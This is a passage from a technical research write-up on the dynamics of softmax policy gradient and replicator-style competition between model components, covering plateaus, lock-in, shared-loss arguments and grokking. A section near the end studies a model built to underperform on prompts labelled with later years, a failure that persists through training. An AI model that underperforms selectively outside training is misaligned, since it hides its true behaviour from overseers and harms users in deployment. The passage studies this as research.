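Each share grows at the relative rate dq_i/dt − Σ p_k dq_k/dt. The sum is 0.8 × (−0.08) + 0.2 × 0.08 = −0.048, so the third component grows at a relative rate of +0.048 even though it has the lowest reward. Under the replicator equation, its relative growth rate would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

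As the logit of the large, below-average component falls, it reduces the softmax total Σ exp(q_k) by more than the best component's rising logit increases it. Normalisation then redistributes the share that the large component loses, and a rare component gains some of it whatever its reward. Using the decomposition of Xu and colleagues, one can also calculate the share below which the worst component still grows. This is about 0.14 when the other two components split the rest four to one.

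The third component's gain is small and brief. While its share is negligible, that share is proportional to √(p_1 p_2), which rises from 0.4 at the start to 0.5 after about 6.5 units of time, when the two large components have equal shares. A third component that started at 0.001 would peak at 0.00125 and then decline.

### A worse component that leads for hundreds of time units

Now let the three components have rewards of 0.9, 1.0 and 0, with starting shares of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. The best component starts with a much smaller share than the slightly worse one, and the component with zero reward starts with more than half of the total.

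Barzdukas and colleagues use a change of variables that makes this case easy to calculate. Let v_i = exp(−q_i), so that a large v_i means a small share, and let Z = Σ 1/v_k. Then p_i = 1/(v_i Z), and the logit equation becomes

dv_i/dt = −(r_i − r̄)/Z

The right-hand side depends on the component only through its reward. Subtracting the equations for two components removes r̄, so the difference D = v_j − v_i follows

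D(t) = D(0) + (r_i − r_j) I(t)

where I(t) is the integral of 1/Z from 0 to t. I(t) works like a clock that all components share. One more relation closes the system. Because softmax gradient flow keeps the sum of the logits constant, the product of the v_i never changes.

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the shares alone, so we can start with Z = 1 and v_i = 1/p_i. The starting values are then 3.33 for the 0.9 component, 20 for the best and 1.54 for the useless one, with a product of 102.6. When the clock reads I, the differences are

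v_best − v_0.9 = 16.67 − 0.1 I

v_useless − v_0.9 = −1.79 + 0.9 I

At I = 50, for example, they are 11.67 and 43.2. The value v for the 0.9 component then satisfies v(v + 11.67)(v + 43.2) = 102.6, so v = 0.199 and the shares are 0.979, 0.016 and 0.004. Numerically integrating Z over I converts clock readings into training time.

| Time | Reward 0.9 | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
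| 11 | 0.87 | 0.041 | 0.085 |
| 31 | 0.95 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| 185 | 0.98 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| 654 | 0.91 | 0.087 | 0.002 |
| 734 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| 770 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.002 |

The best component catches up with the other good component when 16.67 − 0.1 I reaches zero, at I = 166.7, or t ≈ 734. Under the replicator equation, the odds between the two shift by a factor of exp(0.1t), so the best would overcome its six-to-one deficit at t = (log 6)/0.1, or about 18.

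The useless component causes most of the delay. Without it, the same six-to-one deficit would disappear in about 47 time units under softmax gradient flow. The actual delay is more than fifteen times as long, even though the useless component's share falls to less than half a per cent by t = 185. While that component is common, it keeps the average reward below the rewards of both good components, so both their logits rise. The 0.9 component has six times the share, so its logit rises faster, and its lead widens from 6:1 to about 60:1.

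Expected reward never falls. It climbs from 0.32 to about 0.90 by t = 185, stays close to that level for several hundred time units, and then steps up towards 1. On a plot of reward against time, the middle stretch would look like convergence.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, describe the same mechanism as self-trapping. When one suboptimal option dominates, the best option's logit rises faster than the dominant one's only if

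p_best/p_worst ≥ (r_dominant − r_worst) / [2(r_best − r_dominant)]

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The best component's share stops declining at about t = 185, when it reaches 4.5 times the useless component's share. Mei and Osband ran a similar case with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Standard softmax policy gradient needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape.

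### Concentration, and why a worse component never overtakes

The plateau eventually ends. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if the rewards are not all equal, the share of every component whose reward is below the highest tends to zero. They call this concentration, and note that it also follows from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, discussed below. In their language-model experiments, reinforcement learning also drove one policy's share to nearly 1.

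The main step is to show that I(t) grows without limit. The original argument is long, but the constant product allows a short one. Suppose I(t) stayed below some finite limit. Each v_i changes by a bounded amount per unit of I, so every v_i would be bounded above. Because their product is fixed, none could approach zero. Z would then be bounded, so 1/Z would stay above some positive number and its integral would grow without limit, which contradicts the assumption.

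Since I(t) grows without bound, so does v_i − v_best, by the difference formula, for any component i with less than the top reward. The best component's reward is never below average, so v_best never increases. Therefore v_i goes to infinity and the share of component i goes to zero.

The same formula rules out overtaking by a worse component. Let component B be better than component W and start with at least as large a share, so that v_W(0) ≥ v_B(0). Then

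v_W(t) − v_B(t) = v_W(0) − v_B(0) + (r_B − r_W) I(t)

Both parts are at least zero, and the second is positive once training begins, so W is behind B at every later time, whatever other components are present. If W starts ahead, B passes it exactly once, when I(t) reaches the starting difference in v divided by the difference in reward. The 0.9 component could dominate for so long only because it started ahead of the best one.

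W may still narrow the gap, as in the first example, where the 0.4 component grew while the 0.5 component shrank. As I(t) grows, v_i for any losing component approaches (r* − r_i) I(t), where r* is the top reward. The ratio of two losing shares therefore tends to the inverse ratio of their shortfalls, r* − r_i, whatever their starting shares. The 0.4 component began with almost nothing and the 0.5 component with a share of 0.8, but the 0.4 component's share ends up five sixths (0.5/0.6) as large as the other's. By then both shares are close to zero. Under the replicator equation, the worse of the two would shrink exponentially relative to the other.

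### Early leads among equals

Components that tie for the top reward behave differently from the losers. Their rewards are equal, so the difference c = v_j − v_i between two of them never changes, and the ratio of their shares is

p_i/p_j = v_j/v_i = 1 + c/v_i

If i starts ahead, c is positive. Because v_i keeps falling, the ratio keeps rising. This is the amplification theorem of Barzdukas and colleagues.

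If one of the tied components leads at the start, its share tends to one, however narrow the lead, rather than settling at an unequal split. This follows because the product of all the v_i is constant. The losing components' v_i go to infinity, so the product of the winners' v_i must go to zero. The differences between the winners' v_i are fixed, so only the smallest v_i can approach zero, and it belongs to the early leader. If several components are exactly level at the front, they divide the share equally.

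*Rate or Fate?* finds a similar pattern in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for language models that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Among equally good ways of solving a problem, the one that is most common at the start displaces the others, so the model's correct answers become less varied for reasons unrelated to their quality. Equally bad ways instead drift towards equal frequency.

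### How long a plateau can last

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that with exact gradients the shortfall from the best reward falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of steps. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) restates the bound for a single decision with learning rate 0.4. The shortfall after t steps is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest share the best option ever has. In the example above, c is about 0.016, so the bound reaches 0.1 only after about 190,000 steps, but the best component takes the lead after about 1,800. Although the bound is loose, it shows that the length of a plateau depends on how rare the best option becomes along the way. In tasks with a chain of decisions, c can be exponentially small in the number of situations.

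*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this sensitivity to the starting point a "gravity well".

As a remedy, Mei and Osband propose making each option's weight in the update depend on its advantage multiplied by its surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. This removes nearly all the influence of rare options that do badly but preserves most of the influence of rare options that do well. The limiting version removes below-average options from the update, so the useless component in the example could no longer prolong the plateau.

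Mei and Osband's bound on the escape time is logarithmic in the ratio of the dominant option's share to the best option's share, but it also contains a factor of one over the total share outside the dominant option. The method therefore removes the interference from bad options, but rare options still grow slowly. Mei and Osband also construct a case where different situations share parameters and the method settles on a suboptimal mix. On MNIST digits with a shared network, the method still recovered from bad starting points faster than standard policy gradient.

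### Sampling noise and permanent lock-in

Everything so far assumes that each component's average reward is known. In practice, training draws a component, observes a reward R and updates on that draw. Statisticians call the simplest problem of this kind a bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards.

When component a is drawn, the sampled softmax gradient raises its logit by η(1 − p_a)R and lowers every other logit j by ηp_jR. The sampled natural gradient raises the drawn logit by ηR/p_a and leaves the others unchanged. On average, the sampled softmax update follows softmax gradient flow and the sampled natural update follows the replicator equation. The natural version loses its speed advantage when updates are sampled. Mei, Dai and colleagues show that the sampled natural version can fail permanently, whereas the sampled softmax version cannot.

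Mei and colleagues assume positive, noise-free rewards, so every draw reinforces the option drawn. Under the natural gradient, each draw adds at least ηR to that option's logit. If the learner keeps drawing the same option, the other options' shares shrink exponentially, fast enough that there is a positive probability it never draws any of them again. Mei and colleagues prove that this can happen with any option, however poor.

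The risk can be substantial. Suppose two components start with equal probabilities and ηR = 1 for the worse one. The probability of drawing the worse one every time is 0.5 × 0.881 × 0.958 × 0.985 × …, which converges to about 0.41, so the learner never tries the better component in about two runs out of five.

The factor 1 − p_a in the softmax update prevents a permanent takeover. After n draws of the same component in a row, the probability of drawing its rival is still about 1/(2ηRn). The sum of these probabilities over n is infinite, so the learner eventually draws the rival with probability one. With ηR = 1, the probability of n draws in a row without the rival falls roughly as 1/√n.

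Mei and colleagues turn the contrast into a general test. They suppose that every draw selects the same option and ask how fast the total probability of the other options shrinks. If it shrinks as 1/n^α after n draws, the committal rate is α. An update rule is guaranteed to reach the best option only if its committal rate is at most one for every worse option. The softmax gradient has a rate of exactly one, and the natural gradient has an infinite rate. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, since a rule that never changes anything also passes.

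Under mild conditions, a sampled rule that commits to the best option no faster than to some worse one cannot both be certain of success and converge faster than 1/t. Subtracting a number between the best and second-best rewards from every reward would avoid this trade-off, because drawing a worse option would then lower its share, but choosing that number requires advance knowledge of the top two rewards. It is more practical to run the fast method several times and keep the best run, which makes the chance of failure fall exponentially with the number of runs.

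Later work extended the guarantee for the softmax update to noisy rewards. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that the update converges at a small constant learning rate, without the usual methods for reducing noise. *Small steps no more* (2025) then proved that it converges to the best option with probability one at any constant learning rate, provided no two options have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to logits that are linear functions of shared parameters, under conditions on the features.

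The convergence result for any learning rate describes what happens in the limit of infinite training time. *Small steps no more* tested four options with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, using ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. Every run converged at rates of 1 and 10, but one run at a rate of 100 and three runs at 1,000 were still far from the best option after a million steps.

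The paper does not explain these longer plateaus, but a single step suggests a reason. If the options start with equal shares and the learning rate is 1,000, drawing the second-best option once at its average reward of 0.05 puts its logit 50 above the others. The other three options then have a combined share of about 6 × 10⁻²². A million further draws would almost certainly miss them all, so the run is effectively stuck on the second-best option.

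Bounds on regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option, also favour small steps. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, bounds the regret over n draws among k options by a multiple of k log(k) log(n)/η, where η is the learning rate. The proof requires η to be at most of order Δ²_min/(Δ_max log n), where Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest reward gaps, so it covers only very small steps when another option is nearly as good as the best. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) gives the original continuous-time version of the analysis. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) relaxes the condition on η to a threshold for logarithmic regret that scales as 1/k.

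### The comparison with genetic drift

In a finite population, a type can spread or die out by luck alone, which biologists call genetic drift. The standard Wright–Fisher model fills each generation with N random draws from the one before, so a type that has died out never returns. If a type has share p, its share in the next generation has variance p(1 − p)/N. If all types are equally fit, a type's chance of eventually taking over the whole population equals its current share.

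*Rate or Fate?* applies this model to language-model training. GRPO estimates each update from a group of G sampled answers, so the paper adds Wright–Fisher noise to the shares, with a typical size proportional to 1/√G. But the covariance it uses, diag(p) − ppᵀ, describes the noise in the logit updates. Converting that noise to noise in the shares multiplies it by the softmax matrix J, which makes it much weaker for rare components.

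The difference already appears with two components that both earn about R, where the rare one has share p. Under the sampled softmax gradient, drawing the rare component shifts the log-odds by about 2ηR. This happens with probability p, so the change in log-odds has variance 4η²R²p. Multiplying by p² converts this to a variance of 4η²R²p³ for the share. Under the sampled natural gradient, the shift is about ηR/p, so the variance is η²R²/p for the log-odds and η²R²p for the share. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) derives the same proportionality to p for natural policy gradient, which it describes as replicator dynamics plus noise.

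| Process | Variance of the change in a rare share p | Can a worse type win for good? |
|---|---|---|
| Wright–Fisher drift | Proportional to p | Yes |
| Sampled natural gradient, positive rewards | Proportional to p | Yes |
| Sampled softmax gradient, no ties | Proportional to p³ | No, though a plateau can outlast any real run |

Genetic drift therefore models the sampled natural gradient well but the sampled softmax gradient poorly, because the softmax gradient's noise shrinks too fast near the boundary to eliminate a component.

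With fixed rewards, sampling is also the only way for a worse component to rise from rare to a share near 1. Suppose its share is 0.001 and ηR is about 1 for both components. Under the natural gradient, drawing the worse component once raises its logit by about 1,000, which is enough for it to take over at once. Each draw of the better component divides the worse component's share by about e, so the total chance of takeover is about 0.001/(1 − 1/e), or 0.0016. That is close to the 0.001 that neutral drift would give.

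Researchers often interpret practical methods such as PPO as a form of natural gradient. These methods limit how far one update can move a probability, so they would not jump this far in a single step. Mei and colleagues leave open how much this limit protects against premature commitment, but suggest that the same kind of commitment explains why reinforcement learning results vary so much between random seeds.

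## Why a shared loss blocks takeover from rarity

With fixed rewards, a worse component can grow from a tiny share to almost the whole only through sampling noise. When fitness changes with the shares, a worse component still cannot take over in another way if every update descends the same fixed loss. This holds however its fitness depends on the shares, even if it benefits greatly from its rival's errors or from being rare.

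### The argument and its premises

Let A be the better component, with nearly all the share, and let B be a rare component that performs worse alone. The argument has four premises:

1. Every update descends one fixed function, the shared loss.
2. The shared loss never rises during training.
3. Training starts close to A alone, so the loss starts close to A's standalone loss.
4. B's standalone loss is higher than A's.

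If B's share approached one, the loss would approach B's standalone loss, which is higher than the starting loss. The loss would therefore have to rise, which contradicts premise 2, so B cannot reach fixation. This holds however B's fitness changes along the way, because the argument depends only on the losses at the start and end of the path. B cannot take over temporarily either, because the loss must stay at or below its starting value at every moment.

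Premise 2 holds exactly for softmax gradient flow. The logits move at −Jg, so the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = −|Jg|² = −Σ p_i² (g_i − ḡ)²

This rate is never positive. Xu and colleagues derive the same result for squared error. Under the replicator equation, the rate is −Σ p_i (g_i − ḡ)², which is also never positive.

How rare B must be depends on the slope of the loss. If moving share from A to B changes the loss at a rate of at most G, the argument applies whenever B's starting share is below the gap between the two standalone losses divided by G. With a gap of 0.1 and G = 5, the limit is 0.02. Two components whose averaged output enters a squared error need no such limit, because their loss is convex in the shares and every mix that contains some of A therefore has a lower loss than B alone. For other losses, a starting share that is not small can decide the outcome.

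In the earlier example, A always outputs 1, B always outputs −2 and the target is 0. If B's share is p, the loss is (1 − 3p)². A run that starts with a trace of B has a loss just under 1, and the loss is under 1 only while p is below two thirds. B can invade and grow a good deal, but its share can never get past two thirds.

The closest published version of this argument is a theorem by Xu and colleagues about what they call a stationary-loss barrier. It applies to fixed components whose outputs are averaged, with squared error as the loss. The flow can come to rest only at certain mixes, which include each component alone. Once the loss is below the lowest non-optimal loss among these mixes, the output must converge to the best output that any mix can produce. In the example, the loss at these mixes is 4 for B alone, 1 for A alone and 0 for a mix whose errors cancel. Adding any small share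 of B to A puts the loss below 1, so the error must go to zero.

Xu and colleagues also bound the share of components left out of the best mix. Suppose B outputs 2 instead of −2, so that A alone is the best mix. When the loss is within 0.01 of A's standalone loss, their bound limits B's share to 0.1, though the true share is only about 0.005.

### When all fitnesses come from one function

A shared loss restricts the kinds of frequency dependence that can occur. Because each fitness is minus a derivative of the same function, and the order of differentiation does not matter, any two components i and j satisfy

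∂F_i/∂p_j = ∂F_j/∂p_i

In the example, F_A = −2p_A + 4p_B and F_B = 4p_A − 8p_B. More of either component raises the other's fitness at the same rate, 4. One component cannot gain fitness from another's presence while lowering the other's fitness, as a parasite does with its host.

Game theorists call a game with this property a potential game, and they call the single function from which all the payoffs derive its potential, which here is −L. Monderer and Shapley defined potential games for a finite number of players in 1996, and William Sandholm extended the idea to large populations. Hofbauer and Sigmund treat the case of payoffs linear in the shares as a partnership game, in which both players in an encounter always receive the same payoff. The replicator equation is then steepest ascent of the potential, which here is steepest descent of the loss.

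The speed of the ascent is the subject of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the textbook form that *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) gives, average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance of fitness. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) states a more general version, in which the potential V rises at a rate equal to the variance. The derivation takes one line:

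dV/dt = Σ F_i dp_i/dt = Σ p_i F_i (F_i − F̄) = Var(F)

With fixed fitnesses, V is the average fitness. In a partnership game, V is half the average fitness, so the average rises at twice the variance. When B's share is 0.1 in the example, the variance is 1.59, and the loss falls at that rate under the replicator equation. Under softmax gradient flow, which weights the squared deviations by p_i² instead of p_i, the loss falls at a rate of only 0.29.

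Outside these special cases, average fitness can fall while the loss improves. Suppose A outputs 0, B outputs 1 and the target is 1. If B's share is p, the loss is (1 − p)², and fitness is 0 for A and 2(1 − p) for B. As B's share rises to 1, the loss falls to zero. Average fitness, 2p(1 − p), rises until the shares are equal and then falls to zero. Adding the same amount to both fitnesses would change this average without changing the training, so average fitness is a poor measure of progress. The no-takeover argument relies on the loss, which would not be affected by that addition.

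### The prisoner's dilemma

A prisoner's dilemma shows what can happen without a shared loss. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector 5. Let p be the share of cooperators in a large population that pairs up at random. Then

- a cooperator earns 3p on average,
- a defector earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p,
- the population average is p(3p) + (1 − p)(1 + 4p) = 1 + 3p − p².

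Suppose first that each type's fitness is its own payoff. A cooperator earns 1 + p less than a defector at every mix, so the replicator equation gives

dp/dt = −p(1 − p)(1 + p)

Defectors who start at 1 per cent of the population reach 99 per cent after about 6.6 units of time, and the average payoff falls from nearly 3 to nearly 1. Defection takes over from rarity even though it is the worse type by the standalone measure, because a population of defectors earns 1 and a population of cooperators earns 3.

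The average payoff has slope 3 − 2p, where p is the share of cooperators. This slope is at least 1 for every possible p, so gradient ascent on the average payoff increases the share of cooperators from any mixed start until everyone cooperates.

| Share of cooperators | Average payoff | Cooperator's own payoff minus defector's | Slope of the average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.99 | −1.99 | +1.02 |
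| 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.50 | +2.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | −1.01 | +2.98 |

The two processes differ because the gradient includes each type's effect on the others. When a type's share increases, the average changes through that type's own payoff and through what its partners earn from meeting it. A cooperator earns 3p and its partners earn 3p + 5(1 − p), for a total of 5 + p. A defector earns 1 + 4p and its partners earn 1 − p, for a total of 2 + 3p. The difference, 3 − 2p, is the slope of the average. In effect, the gradient replaces the original game with a partnership game with payoffs of 6 for two cooperators, 5 for a mixed pair and 2 for two defectors. In that game, cooperating is the better choice against either type.

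*A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) describes the replicator equation in general as each player's steepest ascent of its own payoff. Selection on own payoff can still climb some function, and with only two types it always does. In this dilemma the function is −p − p²/2, which is higher for a population of defectors than for a population of cooperators, although the defectors' average payoff is lower. The existence of a potential is therefore not enough for premise 1, because the function that training descends must also be the one that defines "worse" in premise 4. Some real training has no such fixed function, because each component's reward depends on the current mix of components.

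### Large steps, momentum and noise

Premise 2 is exact for gradient flow, but real optimisers take finite steps, and a very long step can break the argument. In the example with outputs 1 and −2, if B starts with a share of 0.1, one gradient step on the logits with a learning rate of 100 raises B's logit by 75.6 relative to A's. B's share ends up within 10⁻³¹ of one, and the loss jumps from 0.49 to about 4. A then has much higher fitness than B, but the gradient on the logits is so small that A would not recover in any practical run. This learning rate is unrealistically large, since gradient descent near the best mix is stable only for rates below about 1.1. But the example shows that B can take over by overshooting, without frequency dependence.

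Training more typically happens at the edge of stability, where the loss rises and falls from step to step, so premise 2 fails in the short run. Cohen and colleagues separate the observed loss into the loss along a smoothed path, called the central flow, and a contribution from the oscillations. When one direction is unstable, the central flow follows the downhill gradient without the part that would increase the curvature further. What remains still points downhill or is zero, so the loss along the central flow never rises, and the no-takeover argument applies to that loss. Cohen and colleagues tested this on full-batch training, where every step uses all the data, and leave a version for random batches as an open question.

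Momentum can carry the parameters uphill for a while, but not far enough to reach B alone if they start from rest. In continuous time, the logits move like a ball with friction. Their acceleration is minus the gradient minus γv, where v is their velocity and γ the friction. The sum L + ½|v|² then changes at the rate −γ|v|², so it never rises. For a run that starts from rest, the sum begins at the starting loss, so the loss can never exceed that value. If the logits are already moving when B appears, the limit is the starting loss plus ½|v|² at that moment.

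Noise is harder to dismiss because stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, can move between solutions with the same loss. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained a two-layer linear network to reproduce its input from noisy labels. In one dimension, the network multiplies its input by w_1 and then by w_2, so every pair on the curve w_1w_2 = 1 has the same, lowest loss. Gradient flow would stop wherever it reached that curve, but stochastic gradient descent drifted along it until both weights were 1 or both were −1.

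These two points minimise the entropic loss, which *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) introduced. The entropic loss is the ordinary loss plus η/4 times the expected squared length of the batch gradient. On the curve, this extra term is proportional to w_1² + 1/w_1², which is smallest at w_1 = ±1.

If training descends the entropic loss, the four premises apply to that loss instead. A component with a slightly higher ordinary loss could then win because its gradients are less noisy. With a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 64, the entropic loss adds the gradient variance multiplied by 0.02/(4 × 64), or about 0.00008, to the ordinary loss. Reducing the variance by 100 would therefore offset an increase of about 0.008 in the ordinary loss. Arditi and colleagues do not prove that stochastic gradient descent finds the minimum of the entropic loss, but their trained networks closely matched its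 predictions.

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, observed noise pushing an image classifier toward higher loss. They connected pairs of trained networks with low-loss paths through parameter space and confined stochastic gradient descent to one of these paths. Networks that started partway along it moved back to the nearer end, where the loss was slightly higher but the curvature was lower. They drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates. Without the confinement, the networks left the path, so the experiment demonstrates this push but not its effect in ordinary training.

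Noise can also eliminate a useful component. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studied neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are close to zero. In the simplest model, such a weight grows at an average relative rate μ and fluctuates with relative size ζ, so its logarithm drifts at μ − ζ²/2. With μ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.5, the drift is −0.025, and the weight collapses to zero even though growth would lower the loss. This pull toward zero acts only near zero, so it threatens rare components more than a resident and, if anything, makes takeover from rarity harder.

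The clearest exception remains permanent lock-in under the sampled natural gradient, and that comes from luck rather than frequency dependence.

### When training also penalises large weights

The shared loss may include terms other than the task loss. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, and with plain gradient descent this is equivalent to adding ½α times the sum of the squared weights to the task loss. Suppose A has a task loss of 0.01 and a sum of squared weights of 400, while B has a task loss of 0.02 and a sum of 100. With α = 0.0001, the total losses are 0.03 for A and 0.025 for B. B could then take over from rarity even though it is worse on the task. The argument still holds for the total loss, on which B is better.

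*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns to handle new ones. The paper proposes that a memorising circuit, which learns quickly but fails on new examples, competes with a generalising circuit, which learns slowly. The generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large outputs from smaller weights. Once the training examples are nearly all correct, gradient descent can lower the penalised loss further by moving weight from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

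Varma and colleagues also analysed the competition in a simple model. Circuit i has strength w_i. All circuits give the same answers on the training data, so the task loss depends only on their total strength. The norm of circuit i is w_i^{1/κ} P_i, where P_i is its norm at strength one and κ describes how fast outputs grow when all weights are scaled up. The penalty on the circuit is ½α P_i² w_i^{2/κ}, and the added penalty for a small increase in strength is proportional to P_i² w_i^{2/κ − 1}.

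If κ is below 2, extra strength adds more to the penalty the stronger the circuit already is, which is negative frequency dependence. The penalised loss is then lowest when every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to P_i^{−2κ/(2 − κ)}. In their simulation, κ was 1.2 and the memorising circuit needed twice the norm, which gives the generalising circuit 2³ = 8 times the strength, or about 89 per cent of the total. If κ is above 2, extra strength adds less to the penalty as a circuit grows, and at the minimum only the most efficient circuit remains. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach that minimum, because extra strength adds the most to the penalty when a circuit is rare. A head start may therefore protect a less efficient circuit.

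Varma and colleagues trained small Transformers on addition modulo 113 to measure efficiency in real networks. They obtained memorising networks by training on random labels and generalising ones by training on large datasets. With more data, memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same output, but generalising networks did not. So there should be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient.

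This led to the prediction that a network that has learned to generalise should lose that ability if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking. Test accuracy fell from perfect to almost zero when further training used a small enough subset of the data. As the theory predicted, the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with middling test accuracy, as if the two circuits were evenly matched.

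In ungrokking, the circuit that takes over is worse by test accuracy but not by penalised training loss, because memorising achieves the lower loss once the dataset shrinks. The critical dataset size is less definite than the theory suggests. Runs from random starting weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach about 70 per cent test accuracy, whereas ungrokking runs needed only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept of a critical size oversimplified, since the starting weights affect which circuits training finds.

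Later studies disagree about how much the size of the weights matters. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) derived a delay proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the two solutions' squared norms, divided by the product of learning rate and weight decay. For the ratios they measured, 7.5 to 28.5, and a product of 0.001, the formula gives about 2,000 to 3,400 steps, up to a constant factor. Their 293 runs supported this scaling. On another task, where the final solution had the larger norm, none of 15 runs showed a delay. Truong and colleagues also note that weight decay in AdamW, the version of Adam that most of these experiments used, is not equivalent to a penalty in the loss. Premise 1 is therefore only an approximation for those runs.

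*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) held the total norm fixed during training, at values from 0.85 to 1.15 times the norm at which grokking normally occurs. The networks grokked at every setting, but each increase of a tenth of the normal value roughly doubled the time they took. Grokking therefore does not require the norm to fall. The result still fits circuit efficiency, because even when the total norm is fixed, moving norm to the more efficient circuit enlarges the outputs and so lowers the task loss. The experiment did not manipulate the circuits, so it cannot confirm that this happened.

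Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, found grokking with no weight decay and with rising norms. Their networks learned by distillation, copying the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked a related task. With a fifth of the data, networks without such a teacher did not grok in 30,000 iterations. Grokking without weight decay contradicts any theory that requires it, and Varma and colleagues had already conceded that this sometimes occurs. But distillation also adds a term to the shared loss that favours the teacher's answers, so these results are a weak test of how the two circuits compete under the ordinary loss.

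Speed matters as well as efficiency. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) explains the model size at which grokking begins by comparing the time needed to memorise with the time needed to generalise. Efficiency determines which circuit has the lower penalised loss, but not how long the other circuit will dominate before the more efficient one overtakes it.

### Performance outside the training data

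The argument covers only the data that enter the loss, so it does not rule out failures like Alice's on B-labelled questions. Barzdukas and colleagues also built a model whose policies depended on the year in the prompt. Training on tasks labelled 2025 improved performance on those tasks, but the model still underperformed on 2026 and 2027 tasks. A second round of training, on 2026 tasks, fixed the underperformance on those tasks but did not change performance on 2027 tasks.

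In each round, training favoured the policies that did best on the questions it used. All four premises can hold in such a case even if the winning policy performs much worse in deployment than the one it beat. Developers could add the neglected questions to the training data, which would bring them under the shared loss, but this would only cover failures they have already thought of.

### Components that improve as they grow

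Premise 4 compares fixed components, but in most networks the components learn during the competition. In the model of Xu and colleagues, an expert's output changes at a rate proportional to its share, so the more common expert learns faster. Gaining share can therefore improve a component, which can then gain more share.

Premise 2 still holds when the experts learn. If experts and shares descend the same loss together, that loss never rises. B can therefore end up alone only if its standalone loss falls to the starting loss or below, and the starting loss was close to A's standalone loss at that point. In the example, B starts with a loss of 4 and would have to get below about 1 before it could take over completely.

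But A may have improved in the meantime. Suppose A's standalone loss falls from 1 to 0.8 while its share shrinks, and B's falls from 4 to 0.9 while B comes to hold nearly all the share. The total loss has fallen from about 1 to about 0.9, as premise 2 requires, yet B is now worse than A. This state cannot last if the loss is convex in the shares. Moving a small share s from B to A gives a loss of at most 0.9(1 − s) + 0.8s, so the loss falls by at least 0.1 per unit of share moved. A's fitness therefore exceeds B's by at least 0.1. Since softmax never takes A's share to zero, A grows back, though slowly if it has become very rare.

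## When a worse component persists beside a better one

Under a shared loss, a rare, worse component cannot replace a better one, but it can persist beside it. If the worse component, B, offsets some of the errors of the better one, A, the loss can be lowest with both present. Ecologists also study how a weaker competitor can survive beside a stronger one. Their answer holds exactly for one simple kind of network, and its central test also works for mixtures trained on squared error or log loss.

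### Mutual invasibility

Modern coexistence theory builds on the invasion test, which measures a rare species' average growth per individual when the other species have settled at their usual abundances. This average is the species' invasion growth rate. Two competitors coexist if both have positive rates. Ecologists call this condition mutual invasibility and often test it in experiments, as *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* notes. *Permanence via invasion graphs* (2022) uses "coexist" strictly, to mean that from any start that includes every species, all abundances eventually stay above some fixed positive level. It traces the two-species condition to work by MacArthur and Levins, Roughgarden, Chesson and Turelli.

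The Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of competing populations, turn the condition into a formula. Species j has abundance n_j and changes at the rate

dn_j/dt = n_j (b_j − Σ_k a_jk n_k)

Here b_j is its growth rate when nothing limits it, and a_jk is the amount by which each unit of species k reduces that rate. Alone, species 1 settles at b_1/a_11. A rare species 2 then grows at b_2 − a_21 b_1/a_11, a calculation that *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* also works through. Requiring this rate to be positive, and the same with the species swapped, gives

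ρ < f_2/f_1 < 1/ρ

where

ρ = √(a_12 a_21 / (a_11 a_22)) and f_2/f_1 = (b_2/b_1) √(a_11 a_12 / (a_22 a_21))

The niche overlap ρ compares how strongly the species limit each other with how strongly they limit themselves. Ecologists call f_2/f_1 the fitness ratio, but it is constant, whereas fitness in the replicator equation can change with the shares. A weaker species survives if its f is more than ρ times the stronger one's. At an overlap of 0.5, for example, it needs more than half the stronger one's f.

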